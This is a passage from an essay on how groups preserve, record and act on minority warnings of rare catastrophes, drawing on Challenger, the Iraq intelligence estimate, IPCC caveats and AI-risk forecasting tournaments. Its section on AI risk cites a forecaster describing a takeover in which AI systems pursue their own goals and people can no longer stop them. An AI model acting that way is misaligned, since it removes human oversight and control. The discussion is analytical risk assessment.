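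**Agreed cruxes** are claims that would change people's estimates if settled. Before the inspection, each expert could write down two estimates, one in case the two systems share a power line and one in case they don't. If the nine would go up to 5% for a shared line and the tenth would come down to 0.2% for separate lines, the inspection will bring them much closer together. If the nine would stay at 0.1% either way, the power line isn't what they disagree about, and the panel has to look for another crux.

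**Checks of mechanism** test whether the disaster could happen the way the warning describes. An engineer can trace the cables in an afternoon to see whether two systems share a line, without waiting for an accident. Finding a shared line would prove that one fault could stop both systems, but not that the risk is 20%, because the risk also depends on how often such a fault occurs.

### Storing a warning, looking into it and acting on it

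The minister doesn't have to decide whether the tenth expert is right before doing anything. She can store the warning, give it some attention or act on it, and the more a step costs, the more evidence it should require. In a simple calculation, a step that would prevent the catastrophe is worth taking if

chance that the dissenter is right × risk if so × loss > cost of the step.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 billion and has a 20% chance of happening if the tenth expert is right. This example ignores the small risk if the expert is wrong.

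| Step | Cost | Chance of being right that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Store the warning | Almost nothing | Almost any |
| Inspect the power lines and fix any fault | $100,000 | 0.05% |
| Delay the license and redesign the backup system | $20 million | 10% |
| Refuse the license | $150 million | 75% |

An unscreened warning with a 2% chance of being right would justify the inspection but not the delay. A warning that had passed the screen, with a 14% chance of being right, would justify both. Only something like the double failure in the test would justify refusing the license.

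Storing a warning should require no proof. The initial screen rejected four correct warnings, but if the minister keeps them on record, later evidence can still bring them back into consideration.

Attention is scarcer, since inspecting all 1,000 warnings at $100,000 each would cost $100 million, and people who want to manufacture doubt could file hundreds more. A reasonable standard is that a warning contains a claim someone could check at a cost proportionate to the stakes. The dissenter doesn't need to be popular or have a good record, though a record can help decide which warnings to check first.

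Acting on a warning burdens people who never agreed with it, so it should require support from outside the dissenter's own argument, such as an inspection report, a failed test, or an independent engineer who finds the same fault. The claimed size of the disaster needs support too. If the tenth expert spoke of a trillion-dollar loss instead of a billion-dollar one, the formula would justify refusing the license even if the expert had only a 0.075% chance of being right, and a crank could stop any project by describing a big enough catastrophe.

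## Whether warnings of rare catastrophes survive

Before the minister can weigh a warning, it has to reach her. It passes through five stages, and it can get lost at any of them:

1. **Held.** Somebody believes the disaster could happen.
2. **Voiced.** That person tells the group.
3. **Recorded.** The group's written result contains the warning, with its reasons and its strength.
4. **Read.** The person who decides sees it and takes it in.
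5. **Acted on.** She responds, even if she only orders an inspection and finds the warning baseless.

The losses at each stage multiply. If each of the last four stages lets through half of the correct warnings that reach it, only one in sixteen leads to action. A tool that recorded every warning would raise that to one in eight.

| Stage | What helps | How a warning can still get lost |
|---|---|---|
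| Held | AI that lists ways the disaster could happen or argues for missing views | All the models overlook the same fault |
| Voiced | Private first answers, anonymous Delphi rounds | The dissenter gives in after seeing the median |
| Recorded | Argument maps, slates, published individual estimates | A summary or group statement leaves it out |
| Read | A short dissent printed beside the main finding | Ranking by approval puts it at the bottom |
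| Acted on | Agreed checks and conditions for reopening the question | Nobody is responsible for checking |

Most AI tools for groups work on the first three stages. In several well-documented cases, much of the trouble came later.

### The Challenger launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening before the launch almost hour by hour.

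Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature could fall to 18 °F (−8 °C) overnight. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53 °F (12 °C), and hot gas had leaked past them. The engineers presented their charts to NASA in a telephone conference, and Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53 °F.

NASA's George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch, though he wouldn't launch against it. Others pointed out that seals had also leaked on a flight launched at 75 °F. When somebody asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concerns, he couldn't. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they saw nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, a senior manager told Lund to "take off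 his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers decided to recommend the launch. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered.

Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had to prove that it wasn't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said. Hardly anyone who warns of an unlikely disaster can meet that standard. The tenth expert on the minister's panel couldn't, because that expert also thinks the plant will probably be fine.

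Thiokol faxed NASA a signed page recommending that Challenger launch. At five the next morning, NASA's booster managers told the director of their center that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone had resolved it. The four officials above them, including the launch director, told the Commission they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about them. People may overestimate their own caution after a disaster, but the Commission thought it highly unlikely that fully informed officials would have launched.

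Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room ever spoke in favor of launching. The engineers' view became a minority view only when four managers took the decision, and those at the top were not told of it. A tool that records opinions only at the final meeting would have missed it. A private vote after the break would probably have revealed the split, and a rule that the original recommendation must accompany the final one would have made those at the top aware of it.

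Earlier warnings were lost in a similar way. In July 1985, after a seal failed on another flight, NASA restricted further launches, but the booster manager waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Top officials didn't know about the restriction or the waivers. NASA also had a system for tracking anomalies, but the booster project didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody recorded it there.

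### A dissent that few people read

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies completed a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. Its main findings are public as *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002). Most agencies believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. They cited as evidence its attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which they thought were for uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

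The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, disagreed. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons but saw no compelling case that he had a full program to build them. It thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq was buying so many and making so little effort to hide it. In an annex, INR called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

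This record was good because it included the minority's position, its reasons and some indication of its strength, and the first paragraph of the key judgments referred readers to it. Yet in January 2003, President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

When reporters asked that July how this could have happened, a senior official said that the president and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, "did not read footnotes in a 90-page document" (White House, *Senior Administration Official Holds Background Briefing on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 2003). A week earlier, Rice had called the dissent a standard footnote, some 59 pages away from the bulk of the estimate (White House, *Press Gaggle with Ari Fleischer and Dr. Condoleeza Rice*, 2003).

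Rice's defense was that such estimates contain footnotes all the time. The official added that a president can't disclose every dissent behind every decision, such as an adviser's view that a tax cut should be $18 billion instead of $20 billion. He also recalled that the agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991, which made a reassuring dissent easier to discount.

Any tool that keeps dissent faces a real difficulty, because a reader who finds a minority view on every page needs help to see which one matters today. The objection about African uranium was the last sentence of an annex about aluminum tubes. An LLM could compare a draft speech or decision with every dissent on file and flag the disputed sentences. In this case, it would only have had to match one sentence about African uranium with another.

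The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the public version of the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons left out dissents by the State Department's intelligence bureau (INR), the Energy Department and the Air Force. It also removed the majority's own doubts, changing "We judge Iraq has" to "Iraq has" in a statement about certain biological agents. Accounts conflict on whether a summary written for the president included the dissents. Congressional officials cited by Global Policy Forum said it omitted them, while a later press account describes a one-page summary that reported the disagreement over Iraq's aluminum tubes.

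The dissent did influence one reader, Secretary of State Colin Powell, whose own department had written it. Speaking to the United Nations only a week after the president spoke, Powell said that experts disagreed about the tubes, and he left out the claim about African uranium. The dissenters worked for him, which may have mattered more than where their text appeared.

At a 2004 press conference transcribed by Fox News, the Senate committee that investigated the estimate said that the intelligence hadn't supported several of the majority's main claims, including the one about the nuclear program. The majority had warned of a danger and the minority had said the evidence for it was weak, so a tool that preserves dissent would have preserved the reassuring view.

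### A caveat that got separated from its number

The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by roughly 18 to 60 cm this century. The models behind that range couldn't simulate how quickly an ice sheet might break up. In early 2002 a large part of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf had disintegrated within about five weeks and the glaciers behind it had sped up, neither of which existing models reproduced.

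Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's search for agreement had left out extreme outcomes. In a passage reproduced by Grist, they suggested that the IPCC omitted rapid ice loss because scientists didn't agree on how to model it, although it could have asked experts for probabilities instead. They thought policymakers now needed a full account of the uncertainty, including extreme outcomes, more than they needed the IPCC to establish a consensus.

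The problem they describe can arise even when no dissenter is outvoted. Suppose all ten of the minister's experts agree that nobody can calculate the chance of a shared fault. They might report a risk of 0.1% "excluding shared faults". Everyone could sign that, including the tenth expert, but a reader who skips the last three words would be badly misled.

Oppenheimer told IEEE Spectrum that the IPCC had mentioned the models' limits, but separately from the range. Journalists and officials missed that caveat and took the range for the full story.

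An earlier consensus about the West Antarctic ice sheet had also broken down before the 2007 report, according to the abstract of a study by O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, quoted in Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). Readers couldn't have learned this from the range in the 2007 report.

Some of the concern may never have got past the first stage. The climate scientist James Hansen recalled being challenged to name one glaciologist who expected a very large sea-level rise this century. He couldn't name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets in private conversations and emails. He blamed "scientific reticence" (Hansen 2007). Private, anonymous estimates are a good remedy, and the later ice-sheet elicitations used them.

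A letter to *Science*, summarized in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of several misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The caveat does show that the IPCC wasn't hiding the problem. The IPCC's latest report also moved the high-end risk into a separate scenario.

### Warnings before October 7

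Israeli military intelligence has a unit, Ipcha Mistabra, whose job is to challenge the assessments of the rest of the service. In the three weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, the unit's head warned four times that Hamas could soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings went in writing to all senior decision-makers in the army and the government, according to a Channel 12 report described in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*.

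A sergeant in another intelligence unit had studied Hamas's attack plan and told senior officers by email that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". The research organization IDA quotes the email and a lieutenant colonel's response to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." So at least one senior officer had heard and understood the warnings.

However, the journal article *Israeli Intelligence Was Caught Off Guard* states that Israel had no concrete warning of the attack. Both accounts could be true, because a commander who hears that "Hamas could soon start a confrontation" still doesn't know when, where or how, so he can't tell what to do. The sergeant's warning was more specific about the method, but the officer didn't believe it.

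It would help to know how often the devil's-advocate unit had warned of attacks that never came. A unit required to disagree will also issue warnings in quiet years, and its readers may learn to discount them, much as participants in Nemeth's experiments discounted an appointed critic. Four warnings in three weeks would be a strong signal after years of silence, but a weak one if the unit sent such letters every month. The unit could keep a count of its past warnings and their outcomes that anyone in the army could see.

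A warning at this stage needs a follow-up check. The sergeant could have listed what Hamas would have to do in the following days if the plan were real, and a rule could have required the officer to send someone to look for those actions before rejecting the warning.

### A preserved warning that proved false

Records also preserve mistaken warnings. After the Arctic lost an unusual amount of sea ice in the summer of 2007, the activist Spratt warned in *The big melt* that the ice was heading for rapid summer disintegration "as early as 2013", a century ahead of the IPCC's projections. In September 2013, about five million square kilometers of ice remained, considerably more than a year earlier.

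The words "as early as" make the forecast hard to score, because a later date would also fit them. A claim such as "a 30% chance that less than one million square kilometers will remain in September 2013" would have let readers measure how wrong it was and see whether Spratt considered 2013 likely or merely possible.

According to the same text, the sea could rise by as much as five meters by the end of the century. The failed date is a reason to trust Spratt less about timing, but it doesn't show what the ice sheets will do. A record should therefore store the two claims separately and mark the date as wrong without deleting the sea-level claim.

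### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The historical cases became famous because of how they ended, so they can't show how often good warnings are lost. Researchers studying disagreement about humanity's survival have at least recorded both sides' views as numbers before anyone knows who is right.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-term questions) forecast nuclear, biological, AI and other risks. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants deliberated in four stages, first answering alone and then working in teams that eventually mixed the two groups. They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

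After months of argument, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The two groups had hardly moved closer together.

Unlike Asch's students, both sides kept their views. Each had dozens of members and good reasons to trust its own judgment, whereas a lone dissenter has no such support. Holding steady doesn't prove that either side was thinking well, because people may also keep their views by ignoring the other side's arguments. But the institute published the two medians separately, so readers could see the disagreement, which a single median for all 169 people would have hidden.

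#### Looking for the crux

The institute then tried a more intensive method, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes how 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI spent weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that could change their minds. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%, almost the same as the estimates on the minister's panel.

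The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap. Among the questions they considered, the dispute about AI had no equivalent of the plant's power line, which an engineer can inspect.

The two sides were much closer about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as causing a major fall in population, and the concerned group gave 40%. So much of their disagreement was about how soon the harm would come. A record that described one side as believing in AI risk and the other as denying it would have misrepresented both sides.

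#### How the forecasts have scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
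| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

This counts in favor of the more worried group, but less than four independent successes would, because all four outcomes depend on the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models. Fast progress also doesn't show that AI will be dangerous.

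On green technology, the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

In the tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so their track records are little help in deciding which side is right. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, so there is a good case for reporting the median along with the dissent.

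#### Newer panels

In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. When asked to assume that an AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the experts gave a median of 1.5%. Most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but testing suggested that a model had already reached it by the time the study came out.

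The panel's conditional estimate was more useful than a single probability would have been. The experts had committed in advance to treating the test result as a warning sign, so a reader could update the panel's estimate without reconvening it. Such a sign helps only if somebody is watching for it, and here the researchers arranged the test themselves.

The institute has also started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys the same people about AI progress. Its early results show that experts and superforecasters broadly agree on many questions. Where they differ, the experts tend to expect faster progress. Unlike a single survey, repeated surveys can show whether a minority is growing and whether its members changed their minds before or after the evidence arrived.

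### Disagreement in reports on AI risk

The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, resembles the IPCC's reports more closely. About 100 experts contributed to its first full edition in January 2025. It describes three opinions on the danger that people could lose control of AI: some experts find it implausible, some think it likely, and others give it a modest probability but consider it serious enough to deserve attention.

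That is more informative than saying "experts disagree", because a reader learns that views run from one end of the scale to the other. But the passage doesn't say how many experts hold each view or what probability they would assign. "Modest" could mean 0.5% to one reader and 15% to another. The minister would know the minority's position but not how strong it was, or even whether it was a minority. A short table of anonymous estimates, with a reason for each cluster, would supply this information. It might also make the report harder to agree on, since governments nominated many of its advisers and some governments may not want their experts' numbers published.

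#### When a warning's standing changes

A record also needs dates, because a marginal view can gain acceptance. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia). In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him describing a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them.

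A few days later, Christiano said in an interview that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster had put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% for the rest of the century. A takeover need not kill everyone, so the two estimates are for different events, but Christiano sees much more danger, and much sooner.

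The change is partly in who is giving the warning and from what position. Christiano recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and sits on its safety committee, although he stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. The board seat puts him close to people who can act, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate because it isn't evidence about AI. The evidence he gave for changing his view includes hundreds of new mathematical results, produced by OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, that other people can examine.

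Besides giving his 10% estimate, Christiano proposes that AI developers stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He admits that few people share this view. Someone could accept the estimate and reject the pause, or support the pause only because they worry about theft. A single entry reading "Christiano, minority view" would not distinguish the estimate from the proposal.

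The next year may not settle much, because if no takeover happens, the odds favoring someone who gave it a 1% chance over someone who gave it 10% rise by only a tenth. Christiano also sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). That forecast will be easier to check if someone writes down now what would count as superintelligence and as slowing down.

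### An experiment that would test the tools

The experiments on AI tools described so far measured a minority's weight in a statement, how well a summary represented unusual opinions, or how a group decided and how satisfied it was. None of them planted a warning of an unlikely event in a group and tracked it through to a decision by someone outside, so they don't answer the question that matters most to the minister.

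Such a test could work as follows. Groups of ten assess a fictional plant. Nine members read a reassuring safety study, and the tenth also reads an accident report. In half the groups the report describes a fault that the plant really has, and in the other half it concerns a design the plant doesn't use, which an inspection would reveal. The researchers then randomly assign each group one of three ways to report:

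- an AI statement that aims for broad endorsement;
- an AI report that must include each minority's position, reasons and probability;
- a plain list of everyone's estimates and reasons, without AI.

A separate participant plays the minister. She sees only the report, which she reads alongside several others on different subjects, and can approve the plant, refuse it or pay for an inspection. To find the stage at which any warnings disappeared, the researchers would record the tenth member's private estimate, what that person told the group, what reached the report, what the minister remembered a day later and what she decided.

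The main measure would be how much more often the decision-maker orders an inspection when the fault is real than when it isn't. A tool that makes her inspect every plant would score zero, even though it preserved every warning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% in inspections of faulty plants, the researchers would need about 93 groups for each way of reporting, and another 93 for plants without the fault. With three ways of reporting and ten people per group, that makes 558 groups, or 5,580 group members.

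Researchers could recruit fewer people by collecting the nine majority members' answers in advance, as Bolger and colleagues did. Each trial would then need only a dissenter and a "minister" to take part live, or 1,116 people across all trials. But majority members whose answers were recorded can't ask to see the accident report, so at least some groups should meet live. Testing the plain list is worth the extra groups, because if it leads to equally good inspections, the minister doesn't need the AI.

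## Whether keeping dissent favors caution

There is a simple argument that dissent-preserving tools make decisions more cautious. A minister who has a plant inspected because of a false warning loses the price of the inspection, but if she ignores a correct warning, she may lose the plant and the town next to it. Since ignoring a correct warning is so much worse than acting on a false one, a tool that keeps warnings from getting lost should do more good than harm.

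The objection is that such a tool protects any minority, including one that dismisses a real danger. If nine experts feared a catastrophe and the tenth thought the plant was safe, the tool would record the tenth expert's view as carefully as it would a warning. Minorities are sometimes the less cautious side. The dissenters in the Iraq estimate saw less danger than the majority did, and in the experiment with three seniors and one junior, the researchers told the minority to be bold.

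### The stakes and the formula

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and halves the chance of a loss of 1,000. If the risk is *p*, the precaution saves 500*p* on average, so it pays when

500*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.2%.

This 0.2% is the decision threshold, which depends only on what the precaution costs, how well it works and how large the loss would be. The table applies it to the ten-expert panel and to a reversed panel, in which nine experts are worried and one is not.

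| Panel | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine say 0.1%, one says 20% | 2.09%: act | 0.17%: don't act | 0.1%: don't act |
| Nine say 20%, one says 0.1% | 18.0%: act | 12.6%: act | 20%: act |

A tool that preserved dissent equally well in both panels would still affect the two decisions differently. The lone expert in the original panel can change the decision if the minister averages the estimates, but the one in the reversed panel can't change it under any of the three formulas.

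The linear pool is part of the reason. One worried expert multiplies the pool's estimate by 21, from 0.1% to 2.09%, while one reassuring expert lowers it by only a tenth, from 20% to 18%. In the logarithmic pool, either expert shifts the odds by the same factor, 1.74.

The rest of the asymmetry comes from the stakes. If the precaution cost 75 instead of 1, the threshold would be 15%, and none of the formulas would justify acting on the original panel's estimates. In the reversed panel, the logarithmic pool is 15% or more without the reassuring expert and 12.6% with that expert, so keeping the dissent would stop the precaution. Keeping dissent favors caution when precautions are cheap compared with the loss, but it can work against caution when they are expensive.

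The choice of formula can also affect decisions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A government that would take a precaution only if the risk is at least 10% would act on the mean but not the median.

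### Who holds the cautious view on AI

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it. In a US public consultation on the speed of AI, the small minority needing protection would therefore be the people who want AI to develop faster.

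Worried AI researchers are in the minority, at least on some questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024. Only 9% thought the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier survey. Asked for their single biggest worry, 3% named existential risk. The other 97% may still take that risk seriously, since a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry more about fraud. The survey's response rate was also under 8%.

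When asked for forecasts, experts expect both more harm and more benefit from AI than the public does, so neither group is simply the cautious one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage, while the public's estimate was 35%. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

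Whether dissent favors caution also depends on the size of the disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk if current practices continue. On that panel, an expert who gave low numbers would be the dissenter. But the institute's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

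Much of this gap comes from definitions. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as a loss of more than $100 billion or more than a million deaths, while the institute asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues also reported means, which a few very worried experts can raise, while the institute reported medians. A record of who dissented would be misleading without the exact question and the method used to combine the answers.

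Nobody knows what share of AI companies' staff hold the cautious view. In July 2026, more than 1,200 of them signed a statement asking the US government to help develop the tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Because the signers volunteered, the statement shows that many employees are concerned but not whether most are. It also didn't ask any company to slow down yet. AIWI, an organization that studies whistleblowing at AI companies, has invited employees at six AI companies to take an anonymous survey and plans to publish the results.

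IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a national security survey that comes close to asking about the decision threshold directly. In it, 61% of respondents thought the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the limit they would set for pressing on with American leadership in AI. People who agree on the probability can still disagree about that limit. A record should keep the two kinds of disagreement apart, because an engineer can help settle the probability but not how much risk a country should accept.

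### How industries used dissent to delay action

The best-documented campaigns to amplify a minority view downplayed risks. *The science of spin* (2021) defines manufactured doubt as deliberately misrepresenting evidence to promote an agenda, often a company's. This can delay measures that would protect people's health or the environment.

According to CSTS's *Blowing Smoke*, the six largest American cigarette makers set up a research committee in 1954 that offered well-paid work to scientists willing to question the evidence against smoking. A 1969 document from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, contains the line "Doubt is our product" and describes doubt as a way of "establishing a controversy". Another industry memo, quoted in *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*, describes a "holding strategy" of creating doubt about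 the health charge "without actually denying it". The companies didn't need to win the argument, because governments had a reason to wait as long as it seemed open.

Fossil fuel companies took a similar approach. In 1991, coal and electricity companies planned to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)", according to a strategy quoted in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee. In 1998, a few months after countries agreed on the Kyoto Protocol to cut emissions, representatives of Exxon, Chevron, an electricity company and several political organizations drew up a communications plan, according to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*. The goal of the American Petroleum Institute's *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* was for most Americans to recognize "significant uncertainties" in climate science.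 Its planners intended to measure public opinion before and during the campaign.

A dissent-preserving tool could have helped these campaigns by stating the doubters' case at its strongest, keeping it on record and presenting it to ministers without checking who had funded it. The doubters would have looked like the tenth expert, a few qualified people who disagreed with most of their field.

### Defenses and their cost to honest dissenters

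Disclosure of funding would have exposed some of this. It has to cover more than the expert's own salary, because tobacco companies also created their own organizations and journals (Smith and McDaniel, 2016, *The Policy Dystopia Model*). It should also apply to the majority. If the plant's operator paid for the safety study that reassured the nine experts, the minister needs to know that as much as she needs to know who employs the tenth.

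Labeling a dissenter as an interested party may lead readers to dismiss a warning because of its source. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Many people took this as a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of the company's stock market listing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Almost anyone who knows an industry from the inside has a stake in it, so a label that invites readers to ignore interested parties will also screen out many of the best-informed people.

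Disclosure can also silence people who fear for their jobs. An early copy of the July statement, saved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. A rule requiring names might have deterred almost a quarter of the signers. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* (2026) reports that many AI whistleblowers stay anonymous because they fear retaliation.

Organizers can partly solve this by checking each expert's identity and interests privately and publishing only a category, such as "works for the operator". The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues did something close to this. It named most of its participants and its funder, a bank, and stated that some participants might have commercial or political interests, but it didn't link answers to names.

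Proportional display means showing how many people hold each view. A 1998 plan depended on the opposite, since it aimed to play up "both sides" of the climate debate, according to Associated Press' *Climate disinformation leaves lasting mark as world heats*. A report that gives equal space to a 97% majority and a 3% minority makes opinion look evenly divided. Printing the numbers beside each view corrects that impression and takes little extra work.

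Dividing space by the number of experts who hold each view would put honest dissenters at a serious disadvantage. If one expert in ten finds a complicated fault, that expert would get a tenth of the page, which may be too little to explain it, while the other nine would get the rest to repeat that nothing is wrong. Counts can also mislead, because an industry with enough money can hire more experts. A fair display therefore reports the count but gives each distinct argument the space it needs.

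A rule that answered objections expire would stop people from raising the same point forever. According to *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, two tobacco companies sent a very large volume of material to a British consultation on plain cigarette packaging and judged published studies by unrealistic, perfectionist standards. Almost any study fails such standards, so objections of this kind can be raised indefinitely. The companies also left out highly relevant research from within the industry, which suggests that anyone who files an objection should also have to submit their own evidence on the point.

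But somebody has to decide when an objection has been answered, and the majority may decide too early. On the minister's panel, the tenth expert's warning could have expired before anyone looked at the wiring plan.

A dispute over breast cancer screening shows how hard this judgment can be even for specialists. One large Canadian trial cast doubt on the benefit of screening women in their forties. *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long* argues that the trial was badly run and that the rest of the evidence contradicts it, and likens its continued use to the tactics of the tobacco industry. The criticism of the trial's methods can be tested, but the tobacco comparison rests partly on speculation about people's motives, and the same charge could be made against any researcher with an unusual result.

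A safer version would take an answered objection off the front page but keep it in the record. It would do this only after a check that both sides had agreed on in advance, and new evidence would bring the objection back. A paid campaigner could still look for new evidence, but would no longer get attention just by repeating the old point.

### A voice, a veto and acting alone

A different danger arises if dissenters can act on their views without the group's consent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want to serve the common good and can each take some step alone. Such a group will take harmful steps too often, because one member who overestimates the benefit is enough to make it happen. This is the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, each of twenty countries could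 cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere, so one country could do it even if the other nineteen decided against it.

In their model, each person's estimate of a step's value is the true value *V* plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of *N* people wrongly considers a harmful step beneficial is

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*.

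If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of getting the sign wrong. The chance that at least one person takes the step is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten.

A veto creates the same problem in reverse. Suppose licensing the plant would be beneficial, with a true value of +1, and each of the ten experts can block it. The chance that at least one of them will is 82%, compared with about 0.2% if six of the ten had to agree. Giving every dissenter a veto would therefore be cautious about building plants, but it would also stop most of the good ones.

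Recording a dissent gives the dissenter neither of these powers. Bostrom and colleagues sum up one of their remedies as "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that people can still believe the group is wrong while leaving the decision to it. A tool that preserves dissent makes this easier to accept, because the tenth expert can respect the minister's decision without pretending to agree.

In the model, everyone's errors are independent and about equally large, which isn't true if only the tenth expert has read the accident report. The group should therefore hear the dissenter before it votes. Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing information as the first remedy.

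Their principle seems to count against whistleblowers such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favor their principle, but suggest that people tend to remember the cases in which acting alone turned out well. They add that the relevant group might be wider than those who could have leaked the papers. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses the concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Neither side offers a count of cases. A working channel for dissent would at least leave fewer people feeling that they have to choose between silence and a leak.

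Publishing a dissent can itself be risky. If the tenth expert's warning explained how a saboteur could disable both systems with one cut, publishing it would be hard to undo. A tool can keep the full warning for the minister and the engineers, and publish only the fact that it exists.

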